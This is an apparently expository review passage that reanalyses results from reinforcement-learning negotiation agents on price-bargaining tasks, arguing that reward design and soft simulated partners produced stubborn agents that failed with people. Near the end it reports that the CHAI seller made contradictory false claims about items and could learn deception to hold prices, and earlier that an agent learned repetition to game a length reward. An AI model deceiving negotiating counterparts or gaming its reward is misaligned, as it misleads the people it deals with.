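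The group did not publish how often the simulated partner gave in, but the insistence threshold derived earlier gives a rough idea. With a penalty of 1, holding out against a midpoint offer is better than accepting it only if the partner gives in more than half the time. The simulated partner therefore probably gave in that often, whereas people accepted in 22 per cent of conversations.

One result suggests that hard bargaining does not come from the price reward alone. The length-trained act-level agent was not rewarded for price, yet its average utility was 0.89 and it reached agreement only 40 per cent of the time. In its published conversation, about the same fitness tracker, it offered $36, as the supervised buyer had, and the seller eventually came down to $50. The supervised buyer had responded to $50 with $49. The length-trained agent, which had already asked for $36 three times,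 made a formal offer of $36, and the seller rejected it. Repeating a price is an easy way to lengthen a conversation, and it has no downside if the partner eventually gives in. An agent can therefore learn to be stubborn for reasons unrelated to money, provided that its training partner tolerates it.

### What the failed deals cost

Whether an average utility of 1.00 is as good as it looks next to the −0.07 that people achieved depends on how the average counts failed negotiations. Neither He and colleagues nor Stanford NLP's general guide to the released code explains this, but the group posted the full set of evaluation dialogues online, so anyone could work it out from them.

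The figures strongly suggest that average utility was calculated over completed deals only. If each failure had counted as −1, the price-trained act-level agent's completed deals would need an average utility of about 8.1 to give the overall average of 1.00. If each had counted as 0, they would need about 4.5. Even getting the item free scores only 3 for a buyer whose target is half the listing price, and a seller scores 1 for getting the full listing price.

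On that reading, the expected reward per conversation follows from two columns of the table. He and colleagues did not make this calculation. With *A* for the agreement rate, *U* for the average utility of a deal and *k* for the no-deal penalty, it is

*AU* − (1 − *A*)*k*

For the price-trained act-level agent with *k* = 1, this is 0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78, or −0.56. For the supervised agent it started from, it is 0.84 × 0.06 − 0.16, or −0.11.

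| Negotiator | Expected reward if failure counts −1 | Expected reward if failure counts 0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Supervised, word-level | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| Supervised, act-level | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid with handwritten price rules | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Trained for utility, word-level | −0.38 | 0.31 |
| Trained for utility, act-level | −0.56 | 0.22 |
| Trained for length, act-level | −0.24 | 0.36 |

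After reinforcement learning, the act-level agent scored much worse with people than before on the reward it had been trained on, so it was not giving up agreements for a higher reward. The word-level agent improved from −0.49 to −0.38, but mostly because it had conceded so much to begin with. Oddly, the act-level agent trained for long conversations earned more than the one trained for price, however failed negotiations are scored.

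If failure carries no penalty, the order reverses, and the price-trained act-level agent averages 0.22 against 0.05 for the supervised model it started from. The two score equally when the penalty is about 0.27. For the television, 0.27 of utility is about $11, so the two agents would suit a buyer equally well if losing the set were as bad to that buyer as paying $245 for it. A buyer who minds losing it less than that would do better with the price-trained agent, though these averages are uncertain because the sample size is unknown.

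Counting a failed negotiation as 0 on CraigslistBargain is open to question, because it makes losing the item exactly as good as buying it at the midpoint. A buyer with several similar televisions to choose from might consider those outcomes equal.

The results on Deal or No Deal are less ambiguous, because its rules give both players nothing if they fail to agree. The price-trained act-level agent averaged 3.3 points and reached agreement 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 points and 67 per cent for the supervised agent it started from. These averages appear to count failures as zeros. If so, the trained agent earned about 8.7 points per deal, out of a possible 10 in the published example, and the supervised agent about 7.8. The trained agent got slightly better deals, but too few of them to make up for its failures. The score had no extra penalty for failing to agree, but failures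 still lowered the average because a compromise in that game is worth much more than zero.

### Fairness, and training for it

The fairness column adds no information to the table, because in all ten rows the figure is minus twice the absolute value of the utility (for example, −0.14 beside −0.07 and −0.46 beside 0.23). This, too, was recalculated from the published numbers. The relation must hold for a single deal, but it holds for an average only if every deal favours the same side, which is hard to believe of human negotiators. The group most likely calculated fairness from the average utilities rather than deal by deal. Their fairness figures for Deal or No Deal also match the gap between the two sides' average scores.

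This makes the fairness figures a best case, because lopsided deals in opposite directions cancel out. The −0.07 in the human row must belong to one player in each pair, because the two players' utilities in a zero-sum game cancel in every deal and an average over both would be exactly 0. He and colleagues do not say which player it is.

With that caution, training for fairness does not seem to have worked. With people, the act-level agent trained for fairness scored −0.56 on fairness, while the supervised act-level agent, which was not trained for it, scored −0.12. Among word-level agents, fairness fell from −0.64 without this training to −1.24 with it. Both agents trained for fairness gave too much away. Calculating fairness deal by deal could change the comparison, since the supervised agent's small average might result from large gaps in opposite directions cancelling out, but the published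 numbers show no improvement.

He and colleagues describe the act-level agent as aiming for the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. A seller agent can't see the target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price. A seller that aims for the middle without knowing the target can score badly. Suppose it always sells at 85 per cent of the listing price, the middle of its own price scale. Its utility is 0.4 when the buyer's target is 50 per cent of the listing price, 0 when the target is 70 per cent, and −2 when the target is 90 per cent. The average is −0.53, and it is negative only because of the last case, where the two sides are just a tenth of the listing price apart. This seller's fairness is −1.6 if calculated for each deal and then averaged, but about −1.07 if calculated by doubling its average utility.

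The group concluded that their act-level agents optimised their rewards while staying reasonably human-like. This conclusion is hard to defend when the agents are compared with the supervised agent from which all three started. Training for length produced shorter conversations with people (11.8 messages instead of 14.0), training for fairness produced less even deals on the published measure, and training for utility raised the price of each deal but lowered the expected reward when failed negotiations are included. The agents presumably improved against the partner they practised on, but the improvement did not carry over to people.

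### Splitting the difference

The hybrid's handwritten pricing rule produced the best compromise in the experiment. The hybrid uses the same parser and generator, but it chooses the type of move with a simple statistical model of which act tends to follow which. Whenever it makes a counter-offer, it proposes the average of the two sides' current proposals. It rejects a formal offer that is worse than its bottom line and accepts any other.

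In the earlier television example, if the hybrid is the buyer and has offered $150, and the seller asks $245, it proposes $197.50. If the seller then comes down to $225, it proposes $211.25. It always concedes something, and each concession is smaller than the last.

People reached agreement with the hybrid in 75 per cent of conversations. Its utility was 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the supervised act-level agent, and its human-likeness score of 3.6 was the highest of the nine systems. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a small compromise works better than sticking to a single price. The hybrid scores higher on average per conversation than the price-trained act-level agent whenever the no-deal penalty exceeds about 0.09, by the calculation above.

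However, the supervised act-level agent reached more deals (84 per cent) than the hybrid, and with a penalty of 1 the expected rewards of the two are too close to separate, at −0.08 and −0.11. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the averaging rule, because the hybrid also differs from the supervised agent in the model that picks its moves and in its fixed rule for accepting offers.

The rule concedes in every round even to a seller that never moves, an obvious weakness that these conversations may not have exposed. Against a seller that stays at $245, the hybrid's offers rise from $150 to $197.50, $221.25 and about $233. The rule also rewards extreme opening offers, because an average moves with whatever number the other side names. An agent trained against the hybrid would therefore soon learn to open high and wait.

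## Simulated training with other partners and strategy planners

The Stanford group thought its price-trained agents failed with people because their simulated partner gave in too easily. If so, an agent that practises against a tougher partner should learn to compromise. Later researchers have tried stubborn partners, varied partners and other ways of choosing a strategy. Agents tend to concede more when the training partner refuses, but on CraigslistBargain most of the evidence comes from programs bargaining with other programs.

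### Training against a stubborn partner

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied both the agent's reward and its training partner, then tested the trained agents with people. They used Deal or No Deal rather than a price task. Its players value the objects differently, so a good division can suit both. In one conversation, the human cared only about the book and scored 10 points, while the agent took the ball and two hats for 7. CraigslistBargain is zero-sum, so no price can benefit both sides in this way.

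The group trained six agents, each on about 16,000 dialogues, with either a selfish or a fair reward. The selfish reward is the agent's own points. The fair reward subtracts 0.75 times the gap between the two sides' points, so an 8–2 split in the agent's favour scores 3.5 and a 5–5 split scores 5. The training partner was either a supervised model that imitates people (the arrangement used in 2018) or an agent already trained on the selfish or the fair reward.

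No partner in this training can leave the negotiation. If a dialogue reaches 20 utterances, both sides receive 0 points, so a stubborn partner hurts the agent by holding out until the limit. Chawla and colleagues report "walkaways" for their tests with people, which had about 100 conversations per agent, but the figure includes every dialogue without an agreement, whichever side ended it.

| Reward | Training partner | Agreement rate | Agent's points per deal | Agent's points, failures as 0 | Human's points, failures as 0 |
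|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitates people | 80% | 6.96 | 5.58 | 4.70 |
| Selfish | Fair | 76% | 6.88 | 5.20 | 4.59 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 90% | 6.54 | 5.90 | 6.18 |
| Fair | Imitates people | 95% | 6.32 | 5.99 | 5.72 |
| Fair | Fair | 94% | 6.43 | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Fair | Selfish | 95% | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.59 |

Practising against a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's failures. The agent made more deals but took slightly less from each, and the six agents' overall scores did not differ significantly. People scored much higher against this agent than against the selfish agent with the usual training (6.18 points compared with 4.70) and liked it more (3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.9).

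Even that agent reached agreement 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the people in the original dataset and far more often than the Stanford agent trained for points on the same game (38 per cent). Chawla and colleagues offered their workers a chance at a performance-based bonus, which may have made a poor deal look better than none.

The agent's stubbornness shows much more clearly when it negotiates with a copy of itself. The two copies averaged 1.07 points each over all dialogues and 6.23 in those that ended in a deal, which implies an agreement rate of about 17 per cent. For two copies of the agent trained against a selfish partner, the same calculation gives about 81 per cent.

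Theory suggests that a mixture of soft and tough partners should also moderate an agent's demands. The group tried to train an agent against varied partners, but the training became unstable.

### The sale-to-list ratio

Most later work on CraigslistBargain describes the buyer's price with the sale-to-list ratio. With *L* for the listing price, *t* for the buyer's target and *p* for the final price, it is

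ratio = (*L* − *p*) / (*L* − *t*)

A buyer scores 0 for paying the listing price, 0.5 for paying the midpoint and 1 for paying its target. For the television listed at $275 with a target of $192, a sale at $225 gives 50/83, or 0.60. Despite its name, the ratio is not the sale price divided by the listing price. Doubling the ratio and subtracting 1 gives the buyer's utility from the Stanford formula, which is 0.20 here.

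The average includes failed negotiations. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives them a ratio of 0, as if the buyer had paid the full listing price, and *DialogXpert* (2025) and *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) do the same. A buyer that gets its target price half the time and otherwise fails therefore averages 0.5, the same as one that always settles midway between the target and listing prices. The per-deal figures below are the average divided by the share of negotiations that end in a deal, which separates the two cases.

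These studies also report a success rate, which is the share of negotiations that reach a deal within a fixed number of turns.

*FishBargain* (2025), an agent that bargains for sellers on second-hand platforms, defines "sale-to-list ratio" differently, measuring from the seller's lowest acceptable price. With a floor of $192.50, the $225 television would score 0.39. A higher price would score more, although the accompanying text says that a high score favours the buyer. *FishBargain*'s results should therefore not be included in the same comparison.

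### Seven scripted opponents

In *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020) kept the Stanford division into parser, manager and generator but had the manager adapt to its opponent. They created seven types of opponent by adding rules to a supervised model. The most aggressive type repeats its price to the end in stubborn language. The cooperative type starts from the midpoint, gives way gradually and uses milder words, and the rest fall between these two.

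The baseline agent learned by reinforcement learning in games against itself. Its reward was the same as the Stanford reward, except that the penalty for failure was only 0.5. With that penalty, an agent should refuse a midpoint deal whenever the other side gives in more than one time in three.

The new agent keeps the baseline's policy and looks one step ahead. It guesses the opponent's type from the conversation so far, predicts how that type would reply to each possible move and estimates the reward to expect afterwards. The probability that it makes move *a* is then proportional to

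π(*a*) · exp(*V*(*a*) / β)

Here π(*a*) is the baseline policy's probability for the move and *V*(*a*) is the forecast reward. A very large β leaves the baseline unchanged, while a small one lets the forecast dominate. Yang and colleagues got their best results with β = 0.05.

Their utility measure is the sale-to-list ratio, calculated for whichever role the agent plays, with failures again at 0.

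| Opponents | Agent | Agreement rate | Ratio, failures as 0 | Ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Baseline | 57% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Cooperative | With personality model | 88% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Competitive | Baseline | 42% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Competitive | With personality model | 44% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| All seven types | Baseline | 47% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| All seven types | With personality model | 56% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

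The baseline bargained hard with cooperative opponents. Its deals averaged its full target price, but 43 per cent of the negotiations failed even though the other side was willing to concede. The personality model accepted slightly worse prices and recovered most of the lost deals. With competitive opponents, it got better prices and made about the same number of deals as the baseline. Average prices and the agreement rate both improved across all seven opponent types combined. The "20% higher" agreement rate in the abstract is a relative gain, from 47 to 56 per cent.

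Reinforcement learning by itself had also raised the agreement rate, from about 1 per cent for the supervised agent to 47 per cent. This is a weak exception to the usual pattern, because a handwritten rule made the supervised agent refuse any offer below 70 per cent of its target, and its opponents were variants of the same agent.

Yang and colleagues report no test with people. Their agent faced the same seven opponent types it had learned to tell apart, and even then it identified the right type only 69 per cent of the time after six of the opponent's turns. The opponents' pricing rules also depend on how long the conversation has lasted, so an opponent can lower its price for an agent that has conceded nothing, whereas a person might take offence.

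### Planners for language models

In the Stanford system and that of Yang and colleagues, the module that chooses the strategy also chooses the price. In most planners for large language models, by contrast, a small trained model picks a type of move, such as "propose a counter price", and a large language model writes the message and chooses the price.

Recent planners can reach a deal in almost every simulated negotiation. In *DialogXpert*, a frozen language model suggests a few moves and a component trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. *UP-NRPA* (2026), a search-based planner, includes *DialogXpert* in its comparison on CraigslistBargain. If the columns follow the order these studies normally use, the full *DialogXpert* system has a success rate of 97 per cent and an average ratio of 0.44. Without reinforcement learning, the figures are 88 per cent and 0.30.

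The training improved both agreement and price, and the ratio per deal rose from 0.34 to 0.45. This contradicts the usual pattern, but the resulting agent does not bargain hard. Its conversations last 2.3 turns on average, and it pays slightly more than the midpoint. A seller that settles this quickly also gives the agent few refusals to learn from. *UP-NRPA* rewards a dialogue according to whether it succeeded and how long it took, with some penalties, which encourages a planner to settle fast.

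Planners are built on different language models, so most of their results are not comparable. However, a close comparison is possible between two earlier planners, the one by Deng and colleagues and a successor by He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*. Both play the buyer in 188 test cases, and the same version of GPT-3.5 writes both sides' messages from the same prompts. Deng and colleagues allow eight turns. He, Liao and colleagues trained with a limit of five, but their trained policy averaged 5.03 turns in testing, so the test limit must have been longer, presumably also eight.

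| Buyer | Success rate | Ratio, failures as 0 | Ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a planner | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Deng and colleagues, imitation only | 66% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Deng and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| He, Liao and colleagues, trained policy | 74% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| The same policy, with search on 22% of moves | 83% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| The same policy, with search on every move | 97% | 0.27 | 0.28 |

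#### Better prices, slightly fewer deals

Deng and colleagues' planner first learned to predict which of 11 strategies people had used in recorded dialogues. It then practised in 1,000 negotiations against the GPT-3.5 seller. A third copy of GPT-3.5 judged ten times whether the two had reached a deal, and the threshold for success required all ten answers to be yes. The planner received a reward equal to the sale-to-list ratio for a deal, −1 for failure, and −0.1 for each turn before the end.

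Reinforcement learning moved the average deal from well short of the midpoint to slightly past it, and the number of deals fell from 125 to 115. Deng and colleagues expected this drop, because a buyer who pushes for a better price makes the seller less willing to agree. But a difference of ten deals in 188 could easily be due to chance. The planner's average reward, excluding the penalty for turns, improved from −0.11 to −0.05.

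This result is much milder than the Stanford one, partly because the reward is different. Deals are worth between 0 and 1 and failure is worth −1, so a buyer should refuse the midpoint only if the seller gives in more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the Stanford reward.

The planner also cannot choose an extreme number, because GPT-3.5 fills in the price. When Deng and colleagues had Vicuna or Llama 2, two open models, write the buyer's messages, the average ratio was higher and the success rate lower. They concluded that GPT-3.5 is more inclined to compromise. So although this design separates strategy from wording, the model that writes the messages still does part of the bargaining.

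#### More deals at the same price, or a worse one

He, Liao and colleagues started from scored human dialogues, then trained their policy with tree search, which simulates several continuations of a conversation before choosing a move. The trained policy alone beat the earlier planner on both published measures. The researchers interpreted the higher ratio as greater benefit to the buyer. But the two planners' ratios per deal are almost the same, at 0.55, so the whole improvement comes from closing 140 deals instead of 115. That is still useful, and it is the clearest example on this task of a planner closing more deals without getting worse prices.

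When the search also ran during the test, on every move, the buyer closed 183 of the 188 deals but paid much more for them. He, Liao and colleagues suggest that the search tends to produce compromises because it ends the dialogue once the benefit passes a set threshold. It also scores each possible continuation by how likely it is to lead to success, so looking further ahead does not make the buyer bargain harder if almost any deal counts as success.

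Which version is better depends on how failure is scored. If failure scores 0, the trained policy averages 0.41 and search 0.27. If it scores −1, as in the reward used by Deng and colleagues, search averages 0.25 and the trained policy 0.16, before any penalty for turns. The two are equal when failure scores about −0.60. In the television example, this would describe a buyer who considered losing the television as bad as paying $325 for it.

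### Three hundred simulated sellers

The planners in the table all faced one kind of seller. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested Deng and colleagues' planner on 300 simulated sellers. To simulate them, they gave a language model various personality traits and decision-making styles, and told it to use tactics for resisting persuasion. Overall, the planner had a success rate of 58 per cent and a ratio of 0.31, compared with 44 per cent and 0.22 for a language model without a planner.

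Those averages cover a wide range. The success rate was 78 per cent with sellers given a "behavioural" decision-making style and 31 per cent with sellers described as neurotic, so an agreement rate depends on the negotiating partner as much as on the agent.

The personality labels may not reflect how real people with those traits bargain, however. Sellers described as agreeable made a deal in 40 per cent of negotiations, and extraverted ones in 74 per cent. Agreeable people are unlikely to be so much harder to bargain with, and the difference probably has more to do with how a language model acts out each description.

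Zhang and colleagues then trained their own planner on 40 varied sellers, drawing one for each practice negotiation. The reward was the sale-to-list ratio for a deal, −1 for failure and −0.1 per turn. The planner also received a language model's guesses about the seller's goals, such as a target price, and next move. It succeeded more often across the personality types than planners trained on a single simulated user. This fits the prediction that varied partners make an agent less rigid, although the added guesses may also have helped, and a planner can also raise its success rate by paying more.

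### What a language-model seller cannot show about people

The GPT-3.5 seller in the planner studies knows the item's description and is told to try to get the listing price. Its instructions include no lowest acceptable price, no other buyers and no reason to prefer keeping the item. It can refuse an offer but cannot leave the negotiation. The conversation continues until the judge finds a deal or the turns run out, and only the second counts as failure. These tests therefore cannot measure how often an annoyed person would quit.

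Deng and colleagues had two annotators compare their simulator's messages with human ones. The annotators usually found the simulator's messages at least as natural and as consistent with the assigned role. But a simulated seller can sound natural and still accept prices that a person would refuse. A useful check would compare how often people and the simulator give in after the same offers. The group's human evaluation also does not show whether people would accept the buyer's offers, because the annotators judged the buyer's messages for persuasiveness, coherence and naturalness without acting as sellers.

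Zhang and colleagues warn that simulated users often put the other side's satisfaction first. Instructing them to resist can make them tougher, but the researcher's prompt then determines how tough they are, and nothing ties that level to real sellers. The language model used as a judge can also introduce errors. In tests on emotional-support dialogues, He, Liao and colleagues found that it sometimes judged a patient's problem solved too early, which distorted both the results and the training reward.

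Chawla and colleagues show that results against a soft simulator can be misleading. Their standard selfish agent appeared to score well against the supervised model it had trained with, because negotiations with that model rarely failed. One in five of the agent's negotiations with people failed.

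## Offline reinforcement learning from recorded negotiations

Offline reinforcement learning needs no simulated partner for training, because the agent learns from a fixed record of past conversations. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu, Yang and Levine, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a seller entirely on the recorded human dialogues in CraigslistBargain. When rewarded for price alone, the seller closed only 34 per cent of its negotiations with a simulated buyer, which suggests that agents can learn hard bargaining without practising against a soft model. Adding a large penalty for rejection raised the share to 90 per cent.

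### How CHAI chooses a reply

CHAI starts from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which the group trained further on the listings and the dialogues. The group replaced every price in the text with a placeholder, so the model writes templates such as "I could do [price]". When the buyer sends a message, the model generates five replies and a separate step draws five prices, which gives 25 combinations of reply and price.

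A second network, the value function, scores each combination by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the seller can expect if it makes reply *a* in conversation *s* and bargains well from then on. CHAI then draws one combination at random, with probability proportional to exp(*Q*). A combination that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. Verma and colleagues had tried always choosing the highest-scoring combination, but the replies became too similar.

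Unlike the Stanford system, CHAI needs no handwritten dialogue acts, and its value function helps choose the wording as well as the price. The seller's reward is ten times the final price divided by the listing price, or −20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. In one conversation with a person, CHAI sold a phone listed at $135 for $100, for a reward of 7.4.

### Why replies that nobody tried look too good

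The value function learns by comparing its estimate for each recorded reply with a target:

target = *r* + γ maxₐ *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the conversation after the buyer's next message, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is the value of the best reply the seller could make next.

Taking the maximum of the estimated values causes trouble when the data are fixed. Suppose five possible replies are all really worth 6, but the estimates are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 8, and training passes that 8 back as the value of the previous move. An agent that learns by bargaining would try the overrated reply, get a lower reward than it estimated, and correct the estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction, and its estimates are worst for replies unlike any in the record. For example, the record may contain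 no human seller who demanded double the listing price for a phone. If the network has learned that higher prices bring higher rewards, it can give that demand a very high value, and no recorded outcome will correct the error.

Verma and colleagues tested three corrections:

- **Proposal sampling** (CHAI-prop) takes the maximum only over replies that GPT-2 proposes, combined with prices drawn at random from a limited range. The value function then rarely has to judge a reply that no person would write.
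- **Conservative Q-learning** (CHAI-CQL) keeps the sampling and adds a training penalty, the logarithm of Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) minus the average *Q* of the recorded replies. If a recorded reply has a value of 6 and an unseen one has 9, the penalty is about 3.05. Lowering the unseen reply to 6 cuts the penalty to 0.69.
- **Behaviour regularisation** (CHAI-BRAC) trains another network to propose prices. It earns more for prices with high estimated values but pays a cost for straying from the way people followed one offer with the next.

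All three keep the value estimates closer to what people did. None changes how much a failed sale costs the seller, and none can add evidence about how buyers respond to a seller that refuses to concede, which the human dialogues rarely show.

### Five simulated buyers

The group tested the three versions against five buyers built from the Stanford agents, with 200 negotiations for each pairing. One buyer splits the difference between the two sides' offers, and a "stingy" version moves only a quarter of the way. The other three are the 2018 agents trained for utility, fairness and length. The table gives the acceptance rate, meaning the share of negotiations that ended in agreement, and then the average revenue as a share of the listing price, counting failed negotiations as 0.

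| Seller | Splits difference | Stingy | Utility buyer | Fairness buyer | Length buyer | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI-CQL | 74%, 0.51 | 78%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.70 | 100%, 0.87 | 95%, 0.79 | 88.7%, 0.67 |
| 2018 agent, utility | 1%, 0.01 | 0%, 0.00 | 11%, 0.07 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 42.4%, 0.42 |
| 2018 agent, fairness | 84%, 0.70 | 80%, 0.59 | 100%, 0.72 | 0%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.70 | 72.8%, 0.54 |
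| 2018 agent, length | 53%, 0.46 | 49%, 0.37 | 100%, 0.72 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 0.78 | 80.4%, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 without a value function | 49%, 0.29 | 52%, 0.27 | 21%, 0.14 | 26%, 0.19 | 19%, 0.14 | 32.9%, 0.21 |

The utility agent's results are about as clear an example of hard bargaining as this task has produced. It sold to two of the five buyers every time, at the full listing price, but its agreement rate with the other three averaged only 4 per cent. Its overall agreement rate of 42.4 per cent therefore depends on the mix of buyers. In 2018, real people accepted its offers 22 per cent of the time.

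The other two versions of CHAI closed 80 and 82 per cent of their negotiations, with average revenue of 0.65. The choice of correction therefore made little difference to revenue, and Verma and colleagues concluded that it mattered far less than combining a language model with a value function. CHAI-CQL closed significantly more deals than the length agent, but their revenue was almost identical. CHAI-CQL averaged about 0.76 of the listing price per completed deal, and the length agent averaged about 0.82.

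Averaging over the five buyers also makes CHAI look better relative to the fairness agent. The fairness agent did better than CHAI-CQL on both measures against the two buyers with handwritten pricing rules, and slightly better against the utility buyer. It ranks lower overall mainly because it never reached a deal with a copy of itself. This is probably because the agent tends to wait for the other side to name a price, so two copies may wait for each other until the conversation ends. A real buyer is more likely to name a price at some point.

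GPT-2 without a value function did badly throughout, so imitation alone cannot explain CHAI's results. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value function's effect, because GPT-2 also seems to have had no limit on its prices. It offered a flat listed at $979 a month for $2,800.

### What happened when only the price counted

All the versions of CHAI in that test were trained with the −20 penalty. In a separate experiment, Verma and colleagues changed only the reward. Each resulting seller negotiated 50 times with the buyer that splits the difference. Prices are shares of the listing price, and failed negotiations again count as 0 revenue.

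| Reward for the seller | Acceptance rate | Mean price offered | Mean price accepted | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Price, −20 for rejection (final version) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Price, larger penalty for rejection | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| +20 for acceptance, −20 for rejection | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Closeness to the midpoint | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

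The price-only seller asked for the most and closed the fewest deals, 17 out of 50. A seller trained on the same conversations with the larger penalty closed 45. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the paper does not report how large the penalty was or whether repeated training runs would give the same result. The published averages pool every offer in a negotiation, so they do not show how much the price-only seller conceded.

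Two of the mean accepted prices in the table have very probably been swapped. Revenue should equal the acceptance rate times the mean accepted price, and in three rows it does, within rounding. For the price-only seller, the product is 0.26 but the reported revenue is 0.29. For the final version, the product is 0.57 but the reported revenue is 0.51. Swapping the two prices, 0.76 and 0.87, gives products of 0.30 and 0.50, which fit much better. The published standard deviations of revenue also fit only after the swap.

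If the two numbers are correct as printed, the price-only seller drove buyers away without getting better deals than the other sellers. If they were swapped, it sold at 87 per cent of the listing price when it made a sale, compared with 74 to 77 per cent for the others. The second reading fits the familiar pattern of better but far fewer deals.

#### A mistake by the seller's own standard

The price-only seller earned the least revenue in the table, even though its reward was that same revenue, apart from the factor of ten. The seller with the larger penalty earned more than twice as much.

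So neither of CHAI's rewards made this behaviour worthwhile, and a seller with accurate expectations would have compromised under both. As in the earlier example, a seller with no penalty for failure should refuse a midpoint offer only if the buyer gives in more than 85 per cent of the time. The −20 penalty raises that threshold to 95 per cent. On the Stanford utility scale, with a buyer's target of 70 per cent, the price-only reward is equivalent to a no-deal penalty of about 5.7 and the final reward to one of about 19, compared with a penalty of 1 for the 2018 agents.

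The most likely explanation is that the value function's predictions were wrong. Like the Stanford group's simulated partner, it was trained on dialogues with few examples of stubbornness losing a sale. A larger penalty gives each recorded failure more weight, which may offset the shortage. Verma and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The way CHAI draws its replies may also contribute. Suppose two replies lead to the same sale at 85 per cent of the listing price, but one is ten percentage points more likely to fail. Under the price-only reward, their values differ by 0.85, and CHAI picks the riskier reply about 43 per cent as often as the safer one. With the −20 penalty, the values differ by 2.85, and that figure drops to about 6 per cent. The penalty therefore also makes the seller choose more consistently. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because less consistent choices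 alone would not push the average offer up to 0.96.

The final version had a similar problem. If every negotiation that ended without a sale counts as a rejection, its average reward against this buyer was 5.1 − 6.8, or −1.7. The seller with the larger penalty would have scored 4.8 on the same reward. The group described their choice of the milder penalty as a balance between acceptance and revenue, but the seller with the larger penalty closed more deals and earned more revenue in this test, so the reason for their choice isn't obvious.

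Revenue treats an unsold item as worthless, which favours sellers that close more deals. The price-only seller compares better if the owner can keep the item or sell it to someone else. Based on the published acceptance rates and revenue, the price-only and high-penalty sellers do equally well when an unsold item is worth about 70 per cent of the listing price. The Stanford group assumed the same figure as the seller's bottom line, so under their assumption the owner would have no clear reason to prefer either one.

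### How the candidate prices limit the seller

CHAI chooses from a limited set of candidate prices. In the basic version, each candidate is a random price between 70 and 100 per cent of the previously offered price, a range that roughly matches human sellers' offers. If "previously offered price" means the seller's own last offer, the rule forces the seller to concede and never lets it raise its price. The highest of five such draws averages 95 per cent of the previous offer, so a seller that always chose the highest candidate would come down by about 5 per cent with each offer, and by about 14 per cent after three.

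Some of CHAI's moderate behaviour may therefore come from this range rather than from learning. In a fair test of offline learning, the seller would be free to repeat the same price indefinitely, and researchers would check whether it did.

However, the price-only seller does not seem to have obeyed the rule. Its offers had a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If no offer had exceeded the listing price, the standard deviation could not have been above 0.20, so some must have. Verma and colleagues don't say which correction they used, but this experiment may have used behaviour regularisation, which draws prices from a bell curve with no fixed upper limit. If so, the range would have restrained the sellers in the other experiments but not this one, and some of the gap between 34 and 90 per cent might be due to how each seller's prices were drawn.

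### Conversations with people

Sixteen volunteers each negotiated twice with each of three agents, CHAI-prop, the 2018 utility agent and plain GPT-2. They rated CHAI-prop 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.1 for the 2018 agent and 2.5 for GPT-2. CHAI-prop also scored highest for coherence and for staying on topic. Its fluency score was only slightly higher than GPT-2's, which is unsurprising because GPT-2 generates the sentences for both.

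The group recorded the agreed prices and whether each negotiation succeeded, but published only the ratings, so the study can't show whether people accepted CHAI's offers more often than the 2018 agent's.

The published conversations suggest that CHAI was often too soft with people. It opened at $52 for a wireless access point listed at $65, despite "Price is firm" in the description, and soon agreed to $40. When the buyer offered $10, it replied that it would not go below $40, and then agreed to $35. It sold a couch and love seat listed at $80 for $40 and threw in two chairs. Across the six published conversations, CHAI settled for between 40 and 97 per cent of the listing price, averaging about two thirds. The researchers chose the examples, so that average may not be typical.

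CHAI also contradicted itself. It mentioned a small scratch on the access point and later denied there was one. It said the couch was a few years old in one message and brand new in the next. While selling old phone batteries, it asked for $6 and then $7, which also broke the 70 to 100 per cent rule, and the buyer pointed out the increase. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward discouraged false claims. A seller could also learn to make false claims that help it hold a high price.

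The 2018 agent agreed to sell a $70 filing cabinet for $25 and offered a $175 smartwatch for $50, even though the same kind of agent had refused to compromise in the original experiment and against most of the simulated buyers here. The agent in the user study may have been set up differently, so its low ratings are weak evidence of how people react to hard bargaining.

### An offline seller trained to be fair

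Shea and Yu built a simpler seller in the style of CHAI as a baseline for their own negotiator. It learned from the same CraigslistBargain dialogues, but its reward favoured a small gap between the two sides' utilities. They also rounded prices to one decimal place on a scale between the seller's target and its limit, so that the value function would have to evaluate fewer numbers that were not in its training data.

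They then tested the offline seller on their used-car exercise, in which an even split is $13,000, against a buyer played by GPT-4. Over 100 simulated negotiations, it sold for an average of $13,224, which gave it about 72 per cent of the surplus. Its average fairness was −0.68. A seller based on the Stanford hybrid, which imitates people and splits the difference, averaged $12,978, with an average fairness of −0.59.

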